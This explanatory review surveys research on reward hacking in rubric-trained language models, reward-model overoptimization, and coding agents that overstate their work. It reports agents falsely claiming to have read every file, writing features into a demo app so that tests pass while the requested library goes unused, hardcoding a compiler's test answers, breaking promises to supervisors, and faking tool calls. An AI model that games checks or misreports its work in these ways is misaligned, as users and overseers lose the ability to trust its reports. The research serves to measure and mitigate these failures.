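The first three criteria are presence-based, because an answer meets them by containing something. The last is absence-based, because an answer meets it by leaving something out. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence-based ones 8.6%.

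The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from the RubricHub dataset. They never gave the policy these rubrics. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

### Credit for missing content

The training runs differed only in their questions and verifier. One verifier, the cheap GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a panel of stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The other, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed with the panel on 92% of both. The researchers used the panel only for evaluation.

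Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria that the verifier credited now but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}.$$

Here $N_k$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J_k$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. The sums cover all the test questions. If the new credits weigh 10 in total and the panel rejects credits weighing 4, the rate is 40%.

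| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The exploitation rate can rise because false credits become more common or because the policy runs out of real improvements. Both seem to have happened with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. On the medical questions, the panel's average score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising. The policy still met more criteria at the end than it had before training. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise in the exploitation rate.

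Results were similar on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Under GPT-4o-mini, the policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three types:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, such as naming two symptoms when the criterion required three. The grading instructions told the verifier to require every part.
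- In 34.6%, the verifier filled in something the answer didn't say, such as the reason for a recommendation.
- In 29.4%, the verifier matched too loosely and accepted a related concept or the right general topic.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the three types made up nearly the same shares of each model's total. A stronger verifier therefore seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

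A deletion test gives more direct evidence that verifiers credit missing content. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 remove the content that met one criterion while keeping the generic statements. As a verifier, GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the full answer, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed generic statements instead, the two verifiers kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The required content therefore made some difference, but most of the credit didn't depend on it.

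In one example, a patient asked how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varied by region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model only noted that guidelines differ between regions, and the verifier counted this as asking.

The panel's verdicts can also be wrong. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared several models with medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts' verdicts about as well as the panel members did, and GPT-4o-mini did somewhat worse. Some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore have been correct. This matters less when comparing the two verifiers, because the panel judged both in the same way.

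### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Running the panel throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a signal in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled ten answers to each question, and measured how probable the policy found those answers with and without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is

$$\Delta = \text{average of } \big(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\big),$$

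where $\ell$ is an answer's log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when it can read the rubric.

Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it didn't show when the panel's score had peaked. Developers could stop training when the gap stops closing.

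This works for mistakes by the verifier but not for omissions from the rubric, because the answers used for comparison follow the same rubric. Under GPT-OSS-120B, the gap kept closing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric had come to prefer the untrained model.

### Higher scores for worse answers

For the medical policy trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the researchers asked the three panel models to compare its answers with the untrained model's. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. Without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7:

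| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

A better verifier reduced this loss but didn't eliminate it. In a comparison of all four runs, the medical policy's overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B. The science policy's rating fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

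The gains were mostly on presence-based criteria. The policy met 27.6% of these by weight before training and 42.5% afterwards, while its share of absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, increased the most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

Part of the reason may be that the policy has to answer without seeing the rubric. When the researchers showed the untrained model the medical rubrics, its score rose from 0.25 to 0.75, higher than any trained policy achieved without seeing them. The model could already produce most of the required content but lacked information about which parts would count. Mentioning many plausible items is then a sensible strategy, since a wrong one usually doesn't lower the score.

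The evidence for this explanation is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that meeting more presence-based criteria correlated with longer answers (0.53) and more false claims (0.20), but had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were false. The extra errors may therefore come mainly from making more claims, with each claim about as reliable as before.

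The judges' instructions also matter, because even those without a rubric rated five listed qualities, including conciseness. Their factual correctness score depended on the number of false claims, so a long answer could do worse than a short one with the same error rate. Under the instructions, a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. No patients or doctors compared the answers, and some might have preferred the more complete ones.

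The effect was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where the average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. On 57% of questions, excluding ties, most of the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Missing criteria or bad arithmetic

The scoring method may be a problem as well as the rubric's omissions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the decline in medical answers to adding up the scores for each criterion. In a weighted sum, an answer can leave out the most important advice and make up the points by meeting several easy criteria. In one case, the trained model didn't advise calling 911 until after 2,165 characters.

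The researchers measured this incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on the usual weighted sum. Its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but it fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians had agreed on and the researchers had kept out of training. This separate set covers things like whether an emergency referral is clear.

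Grouping the same criteria, and giving credit only when an answer met every criterion in a group, recovered about a third of this loss. Shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. So how the criteria are combined matters even when their wording stays the same. The full repair, ProRubric, also cancels a group's credit when an answer fails in a specified way, such as by delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8 on the physicians' separate criteria, still far below the untrained model.

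Training on rubrics doesn't make every kind of answer worse. For writing, two judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained model. For science, the judges disagreed, with one preferring the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%.

A reward that also counts unnecessary and false content provides a useful control. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, treat the usual rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that an answer covers. They add precision, the share of its sentences that are both necessary and correct. Their reward, FORK, combines the two:

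$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\,\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

A model decides which sentences are necessary by matching them to criteria. Sentences that address the same criterion share one point of credit, so repetition earns nothing extra.

Suppose four of an answer's ten sentences are necessary and correct, and its recall is 0.8. With $\beta = 1$, its reward is 0.53. Adding five useless sentences leaves recall at 0.8 but lowers the reward to 0.40.

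On medical questions from RubricHub, a policy trained on recall alone beat the untrained model in 10.6% of comparisons. A policy trained with FORK beat it in 68.0%, with similar recall, so training on these questions need not cause the decline. The main judge used the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues' study, which favour the qualities that FORK rewards, but the FORK-trained policy also won under other instructions.

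*ConRub-Med* (2026) reports a similar result from a simpler change. Penalizing incorrect content shortened answers and raised the average score on medical tests from 49.26 to 51.51, even though the reward during training was lower.

### Dropping, balancing and rewriting criteria

Other repairs keep the rubric reward but make it harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly ignores some criteria at each training step. It grades all answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A habit that satisfies only one criterion then earns nothing on steps that omit that criterion.

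They tested 8-billion-parameter policies on two benchmarks with different questions from those used in training, and a stronger model graded the answers:

| Benchmark | Dropout | Best score | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| HealthBench-Hard (medicine) | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| ResearchQA (science) | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| ResearchQA (science) | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

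Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The best scores with and without dropout were close, so developers who knew when to stop training could get most of the benefit without it. On average, dropout leaves the relative weights of the criteria unchanged, and it can't add a criterion that is missing from the checklist.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria cover the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. Dropping similar criteria together improved scores further in both subjects. An alternative method, giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most, scored 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, worse than no repair. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

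Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, instead balance different kinds of criteria. In their chat experiments, the total rubric score kept rising while scores on conciseness criteria fell. They sort the criteria into broad dimensions, such as factual reliability and communication style. For each dimension, they measure how many standard deviations an answer scores above or below its group's average, then average these results with equal weights.

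For example, suppose content carries 90% of the weight and style 10%. One answer scores 0.8 on content and 0 on style, while another scores 0.6 on content and 1 on style. The first has the higher weighted sum, 0.72 to 0.64. If these are the only two answers in the group, each is one standard deviation above the mean on one dimension and one below it on the other, so the balanced method gives a tie.

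With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the method raised the late-training average on a chat benchmark from 67.4 to 72.5, compared with 69.5 for the better of two dropout settings. On ResearchQA, the average rose from 79.6 to 83.2. In medicine, where the dimensions were already more balanced, it rose from 53.8 to 55.7, about the same as with dropout. Averaging the dimensions without standardizing them first lowered the chat score to 64.8, because dimensions with widely spread scores then dominated.

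Balancing cannot help with a dimension the rubric lacks. For chat, Xia and colleagues added a conventional reward model and kept only the part of its score that the rubric's dimensions didn't explain. This raised the average to 79.6. The conventional reward model alone reached 77.1, well above the rubric, so an explicit checklist isn't necessarily the better reward.

Rewriting the rubric can clarify vague criteria and add missing ones. Fan and Yoon alternate between training the policy and revising the rubric in response to its mistakes. A revision might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". They also give more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. For each criterion, the verifier scores whether the answer meets it, contains the required content and has support for that content. The lowest of the three scores determines the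 credit.

With an 8-billion-parameter policy, this raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of questions about medical research, from 70.0% with ordinary GRPO to 76.8%. The accuracy score on HealthBench-Hard rose from 7.2 to 10.3. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, the HealthBench-Hard score rose from 10.6 to 13.0, but a variant of GRPO that does not change the rubric reached 13.3. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

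The revised rubric alone didn't reproduce the gain. A new 4-billion-parameter policy trained on the final version scored 9.0, lower than ordinary GRPO with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest the revisions help because they match the mistakes the policy is making at the time. Developers may therefore need to keep revising a rubric as they train.

Some loopholes are easy to find before training, though. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one model write bad answers that pass every criterion and another revise the rubric to catch them. One answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks because the rubric only required it to name the capital of France. On pairs of answers of known relative quality, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1% before the repairs, although the number of criteria barely grew. Policies trained on the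 repaired rubrics also did better on most general chat tests, including those that control for length, but the study didn't test medical training.

### Evidence checks that reward keywords

Adding a criterion can backfire if the verifier checks it poorly. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked answers for keywords from a reference answer. Another also gave credit for visual evidence, again using keywords, and penalized invented details. A much larger model then judged how often the trained policies hacked their reward:

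| Policy size (parameters) | Answer keywords | Answer and evidence keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The increases are small but occur at every size. Yao and colleagues attribute them to a new shortcut, in which a policy names objects to earn the evidence credit without basing its answer on the image. Their reward was a fixed rule, not a learned model, but a policy could similarly exploit a rubric verifier that matches topics loosely.

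When a vision-language model checked the evidence instead, hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that the reliability of the check matters more than the amount of information it adds. But this second experiment used questions about charts, so the task changed along with the verifier. The same large model was also both the training judge and the final evaluator, which could have hidden any exploitation of that model's mistakes.

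### Does listing a criterion make it salient?

Listing a feature in a checklist probably makes a judge detect it more readily, which is what salience means for a learned reward. Psychologists use the term for what draws attention automatically, whereas a checklist directs attention deliberately. The same three models reversed their preference between the same two sets of answers when they had the rubric. That comparison doesn't isolate the rubric's effect, because the instructions without it drew attention to other qualities, such as conciseness.

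Salience is less useful for explaining what happens to qualities that the rubric omits. As in the theory of omitted attributes, these qualities don't directly affect the reward, however noticeable they are. For example, padding is easy to see, but it doesn't directly lower the score if no criterion mentions it.

The concept applies better to the listed criteria. Detecting that an answer mentions a topic is easier than checking that it makes the required claim correctly. The 7.3-point reward for naming an item and the credits that remained after deletion suggest verifiers overweight mentions.

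An experiment could separate these effects by training policies on different rubrics for the same medical questions. One rubric would list side effects but not doses, and another would list doses but not side effects. Experts who had not seen the rubrics would check each policy's answers for both kinds of content. If each policy improved only on the content its rubric listed, listing would be the cause. Two more rubrics could list both kinds of content with equal weights, one requiring only a mention and the other a correct explanation. Comparing policies trained on these two rubrics would show how much harm comes from rewarding what is easy to detect.

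## Coding agents that report more than they did

When a coding agent finishes a long task, the user usually sees a closing message and perhaps some test results, but not the hundreds of steps behind them. The user will easily notice a claim that the work is complete, but may not notice that the agent never opened a file. Commercial agents often claim to have finished when they haven't done all the work, though it is harder to tell whether a reward taught them to do this.

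### Checking reports against tool records

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues introduced OverclaimBench, a set of five file-review tasks. Agents had to audit a billing service's security, review an infrastructure configuration, decide whether a payments service was ready for release, vet 240 mathematical proofs, and plan a software team's work from 519 documents. The prompts were neutral and asked the agents to say how they had scoped their review. Each task's files fit within the context window of every proprietary model, so those agents had room to read everything.

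Eight proprietary models ran in their companies' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. That left 1,140 runs.

The researchers measured reading from each agent's tool-call record. A whole file counted as touched if a tool showed the agent even one line that appears in no other file. Reading by subagents, the helpers to which an agent delegates work, counted too. Even by this standard, agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs.

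This lenient measure misses some false reports. Among the runs that touched every file, 17.8% read less than half of the lines. In one run that touched every file, GPT-5.6-sol read 57% of the lines and then reported reading all 240 proofs, which the benchmark did not count as a false report.

The language model Claude Opus 4.8 then judged the incomplete runs. It received the agent's report and a list of touched and untouched files, and decided whether the report disclosed the gap, omitted it, or falsely claimed a full review.

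| Model | Touched every file | Incomplete: admitted the gap | Incomplete: left it out | Incomplete: claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
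| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| **All runs** | **32%** | **20%** | **28%** | **53%** |

In 80.4% of the incomplete runs, the agent either hid the gap in its work or denied it. The false claims are firmer evidence than the omissions, because whether an omission misleads depends on what a reader would assume. In one omission, GPT-5.6-terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service, but didn't mention that it had opened only 136 of them. Claude Opus 5 falsely wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample," when it had never opened 46 of them.

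Smyth and colleagues had the judge assess each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. Most disagreements were about whether a report had claimed a full review or only failed to mention the gap. This consistency does not show that the verdicts were correct, and the researchers do not report comparing them with human ones.

The rates also depend on the tasks. The researchers developed them mainly by testing Claude Opus, and made the collections large and interconnected because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. The newest models they tested were from the Claude 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok-4.6 generation, and the models released since then may behave differently.

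### What a false report hides

The researchers planted 15 defects across the five tasks, such as a billing service that stored and returned full card numbers. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects they could have found, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file.

The false claim itself probably doesn't cause the misses. When all the evidence for a defect had entered an agent's context, the agent reported the defect 83.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% otherwise. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects, 76.8%, partly because many of these admissions came from the difficult proof review, but they had warned their users. A user who believes a false claim may skip checks that are still needed.

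Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 further reviews in which they either required or prohibited subagents. With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the share of defects reported rose from 49.9% to 69.6%. But among reviews that were still incomplete, the share in which the agent hid or denied the gap rose from 80.7% to 93.8%.

The researchers conclude that delegation makes misleading reports less common because fewer reviews are incomplete, but it doesn't make reports more honest. By their figures, 276 of 600 reviews were misleading without subagents and 183 of 600 with them.

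### A working demonstration and an unused library

An agent can also pass accurate tests without delivering what the user requested. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave GitHub's Copilot agent a data table written in React, a framework for web interfaces. The agent had to rebuild the table in another framework, Angular, as a library other programmers could reuse. A hidden suite of 222 tests compared the new table's behaviour with the original's in a browser.

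In some runs, the agent had no access to the tests. In others, it could run them any number of times but saw only their names and whether each passed. One set of instructions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". A looser set removed this warning and some other guidance. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 three times each under all three conditions.

The tests operate a web page, so they need a demonstration app that uses the library. In 7 of the 12 runs with tests available, the agent wrote features such as sorting, selection or column resizing directly into the demonstration app. The library either lacked those features or contained a version that the app never used.

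| Conditions | Claude's scores | GPT's scores | Runs with unused or missing library features |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests | 165–189 | 148–173 | 0 of 6 |
| Tests, with the warning | 222 in every run | 161, 221, 222 | 2 of 6 |
| Tests, looser instructions | 222 in every run | 221–222 | 5 of 6 |

To confirm that features were unused, the researchers replaced the library's code for them with code that does nothing. In one GPT run, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run whose demonstration did use the library, only 17 passed after the same change. For all 12 features that the researchers had classified as present but unused, replacing the code did not affect the test results.

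The agents did not mention the problem in their reports. One GPT agent listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among its work, but it had put everything in a single 1,758-line app file and created no library.

Claude also skipped other work when it had access to the tests. It wrote neither its own unit tests nor a file for publishing the library in any of those six runs, including four in which the library worked fully, though it always wrote both without access.

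The contrast with the runs that had no tests is weaker than it looks in the table. The agents in those runs supplied no demonstration to score, so the researchers wrote one for each library and made it use the library's features. The audit therefore couldn't have found a demonstration that bypassed the library. The replacement experiment avoids this problem because it examines only what the agents built. One of the libraries from the runs without tests also had no code for arrow-key navigation, which the audit didn't count as a missing feature.

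Access to the tests also raised scores from at most 189 to at least 221 whenever an agent used them, and in four Claude runs the reusable library had all the tested behaviour. A GPT agent that had access but never ran the tests built a genuine library and scored 161. The study covers only two models and one task, so it shows that a conspicuous check can displace the requested work, but not how often this happens.

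Ma and colleagues don't call this reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and a correct library would have passed them all. It would qualify in the broader sense of the term, with the test score as the proxy.

### Passing visible tests, failing hidden ones

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) compares pass rates on visible and hidden tests for 30 larger programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check each required feature separately, while the hidden tests combine the features as a real user would. In a database task, for example, visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a hidden test does all three in one query. Its measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

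Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because its code for grouping rows couldn't find columns from a joined table. Large gaps between visible and hidden scores were more common on larger tasks. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, though size was a poor predictor of the gap in individual runs.

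In the most blatant case, an agent building a C compiler ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the results in a 2,900-line table, and delivered a program that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Although nobody was training the model, the search program that managed the attempts kept the lookup table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

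Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gaps came from features that did not work together or from unusual cases that the program handled wrongly, which may reflect a lack of skill. Zhao and colleagues tested this by making some combined tests visible. The gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, so the agent had been able to do better on that task but had lacked the signal. The gap grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. A positive gap therefore means that visible tests overstate quality, but it is not enough on its own to distinguish gaming from inability, although the researchers call it the "reward hacking gap".

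### Evidence that training rewards apparent success

Ryan Greenblatt describes a similar pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), based on months of using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one case, he asked an agent to switch a program to asynchronous code, which lets the program do other work while waiting. The agent added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code, and the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept compatibility.

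Greenblatt calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking". He suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks rewarded models for skipping parts where failure would be obvious and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. He thinks this produced a collection of habits rather than one coherent goal. His evidence is mostly personal experience on unusually hard tasks, and he could not inspect the training rewards.

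According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts. Under the same incentive, Lang and colleagues' software assistant learned to hide its error messages. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Yet 93.6% of the later GPT-5.6 models' incomplete reviews on OverclaimBench were misleading. Either this training did not carry over to long file reviews, or something else also causes false reports.

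*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), the full paper on OpenAI and Apollo Research's coding-style tests of o3, extends the method to honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its coding task.

The researchers took an early and a late version of o3 from the same training run. They fine-tuned copies on invented documents in which the grader rewarded either finishing tasks or honesty, while OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. These are the shares of runs in which each copy broke its promise:

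| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Fine-tuning the late version on documents that favoured finishing the task barely changed how often it broke its promise, whereas documents about a grader that rewards honesty changed its behaviour greatly. This would make sense if the model already expected a reward for finishing. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, also showed a small gap early in training and a large one late.

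To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of another model, one to please the user, one the grader and one the developer. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please the user leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that copy's weaker training and to the same lean in the original model. The bias would matter less for o3, where the main evidence is a change over time.

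These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it expects its grader to reward. They don't by themselves explain false reports, because a reward-seeking model would disclose unread files if it expected a reward for that. The explanation also requires graders that favour claims of completion, or a model that expects them to.

### Saving effort, losing track and copying human reports

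Agents might stop early simply to save effort. Greenblatt noticed Opus 4.5 often finished just before its context window filled up. He suggests training may have penalized long outputs or cut off attempts that ran over the limit. This could explain why files go unread, but not why agents claim to have read them, since an accurate count takes no more words than a false one. Saving effort also explains little in *Building to the Test*. Claude worked for 65 to 221 minutes with the tests and 17 to 27 without them, yet the neglected libraries all came from the longer runs.

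Poor tracking is a better explanation for some false reports. After thousands of lines of tool output, an agent may lose track of what it has opened, and an agent that delegates has to rely on its subagents' summaries. This would fit the higher rate of misleading reports among incomplete reviews that used subagents. But poor tracking can hardly explain the Claude Sonnet 5 run that opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading them all in full. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it.

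Greenblatt also found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed all its instructions, it typically said immediately that it had not. The agent therefore had access to this information, although the question may have prompted it to check work it had not yet reviewed.

Agents can also misreport a file they have read. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single proof with a faulty step and asked it to approve the proof. In some runs, the model restated the step in its correct form without noting the change, then reported that it had checked the argument line by line. The model may have recognised a familiar proof and described the usual version instead of the one it was given.

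Language models could also pick up the habit of overclaiming from the human writing they first learn from. People's review reports often state that the reviewer has read everything but seldom list unopened files, and a model could reproduce this wording without any reward for it. OverclaimBench can't test this because it compares finished products. Running the same model on the tasks before and after reinforcement learning would show how much of the habit was already there before that training.

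The situation also affects how often models deceive. In *DECEPEVAL*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models pairs of tasks that differed only in an added pressure, incentive, opportunity or conflict, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to replacement. On long tasks, the added condition raised the rate of deceptive behaviour by an average of 56 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate rose from 1.5% to 47.8%. A language model judged the behaviour, and it agreed with people's combined verdicts on 97% of a sample of 100. Each model had the same training in both versions, so past rewards alone cannot explain the difference, though they may have taught the models how to respond to such prompts.

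### Different rewards, same behaviour

Behaviour after training does not identify the reward that produced it. Suppose a grader gives an honest report of a partial review a score of $h$. A claim of a full review scores 1 if the grader believes it and 0 if the grader discovers that it is false, which happens with probability $q$. The false claim then earns more on average whenever

$$1 - q > h.$$

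Suppose a false claim of success earns a reward of 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it. One grader might catch only 5% of false claims and give honest partial reports 0.8, while another might catch half and give honest partial reports only 0.3. Both would train an agent to overclaim, because false claims would earn 0.15 more than honest reports on average under the first grader and 0.2 more under the second. The most obvious repair for the first grader is to check more claims. The second already checks many, so it should give honest partial reports a higher reward.

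The reward might even have been accurate. Smyth and colleagues point out that if every training task was easy enough to finish, agents that reported completion were always telling the truth. Training would then never have distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and the difference would appear only on longer tasks. The programs in Wen and colleagues' study, which earned full reward for passing two simple tests, are easier to interpret because the researchers chose the reward. To interpret commercial agents' behavior, outsiders would need the developer's training records or an experiment that trains copies of one model, some with graders that see the tool calls and some with graders that don't.

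Users can guard against false reports without knowing their cause. A program can count the files an agent opened and attach the count to the agent's report, much as OverclaimBench does. This check becomes less reliable if agents learn to forge the record. An investigation cited by Smyth and colleagues reported clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI agents' July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

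A separate reviewer can improve the quality of the work. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three correct programs. A model that started without the builder's conversation wrote tests that caught more of the faults than the builder's own tests did, but they also raised a few false alarms. Using a model from another company did not improve the results further. The builder had understood the specification and written correct code, so its tests were weak only because it had not thought of everything. Greenblatt adds that reviewers do better when the user tells them which kind of cheating to look for, and worse when they trust the first agent's account of its work.

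## Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

To reduce the effect of errors in a learned reward, developers train several reward models, known as an ensemble, and lower the reward for answers on which the models disagree. This works against flaws that only one or two of the models have. It fails when all of them overrate the same conspicuous feature, which is likely if they all learned from the same judgments.

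### Measuring overoptimization

Measuring how true quality changes during training takes a large number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human labelers. They had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and they treated its scores as the true objective. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a language model against each proxy.

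They used reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured optimization by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With the starting policy's average set to zero, the gold score $R$ followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

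Here $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimization lowers the score. Both depend on the proxy. The best-of-$n$ curve reaches its peak of $\alpha^2/4\beta$ at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best-of-$n$ curve reaches its peak of 1.25 at $d = 2.5$, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

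Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Under reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same for every proxy size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization. Training on four times as much new data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings.

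Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are better within the usual range of lengths, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond that range. Random noise alone would not explain the decline. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, average quality still rises with the proxy score, but more slowly.

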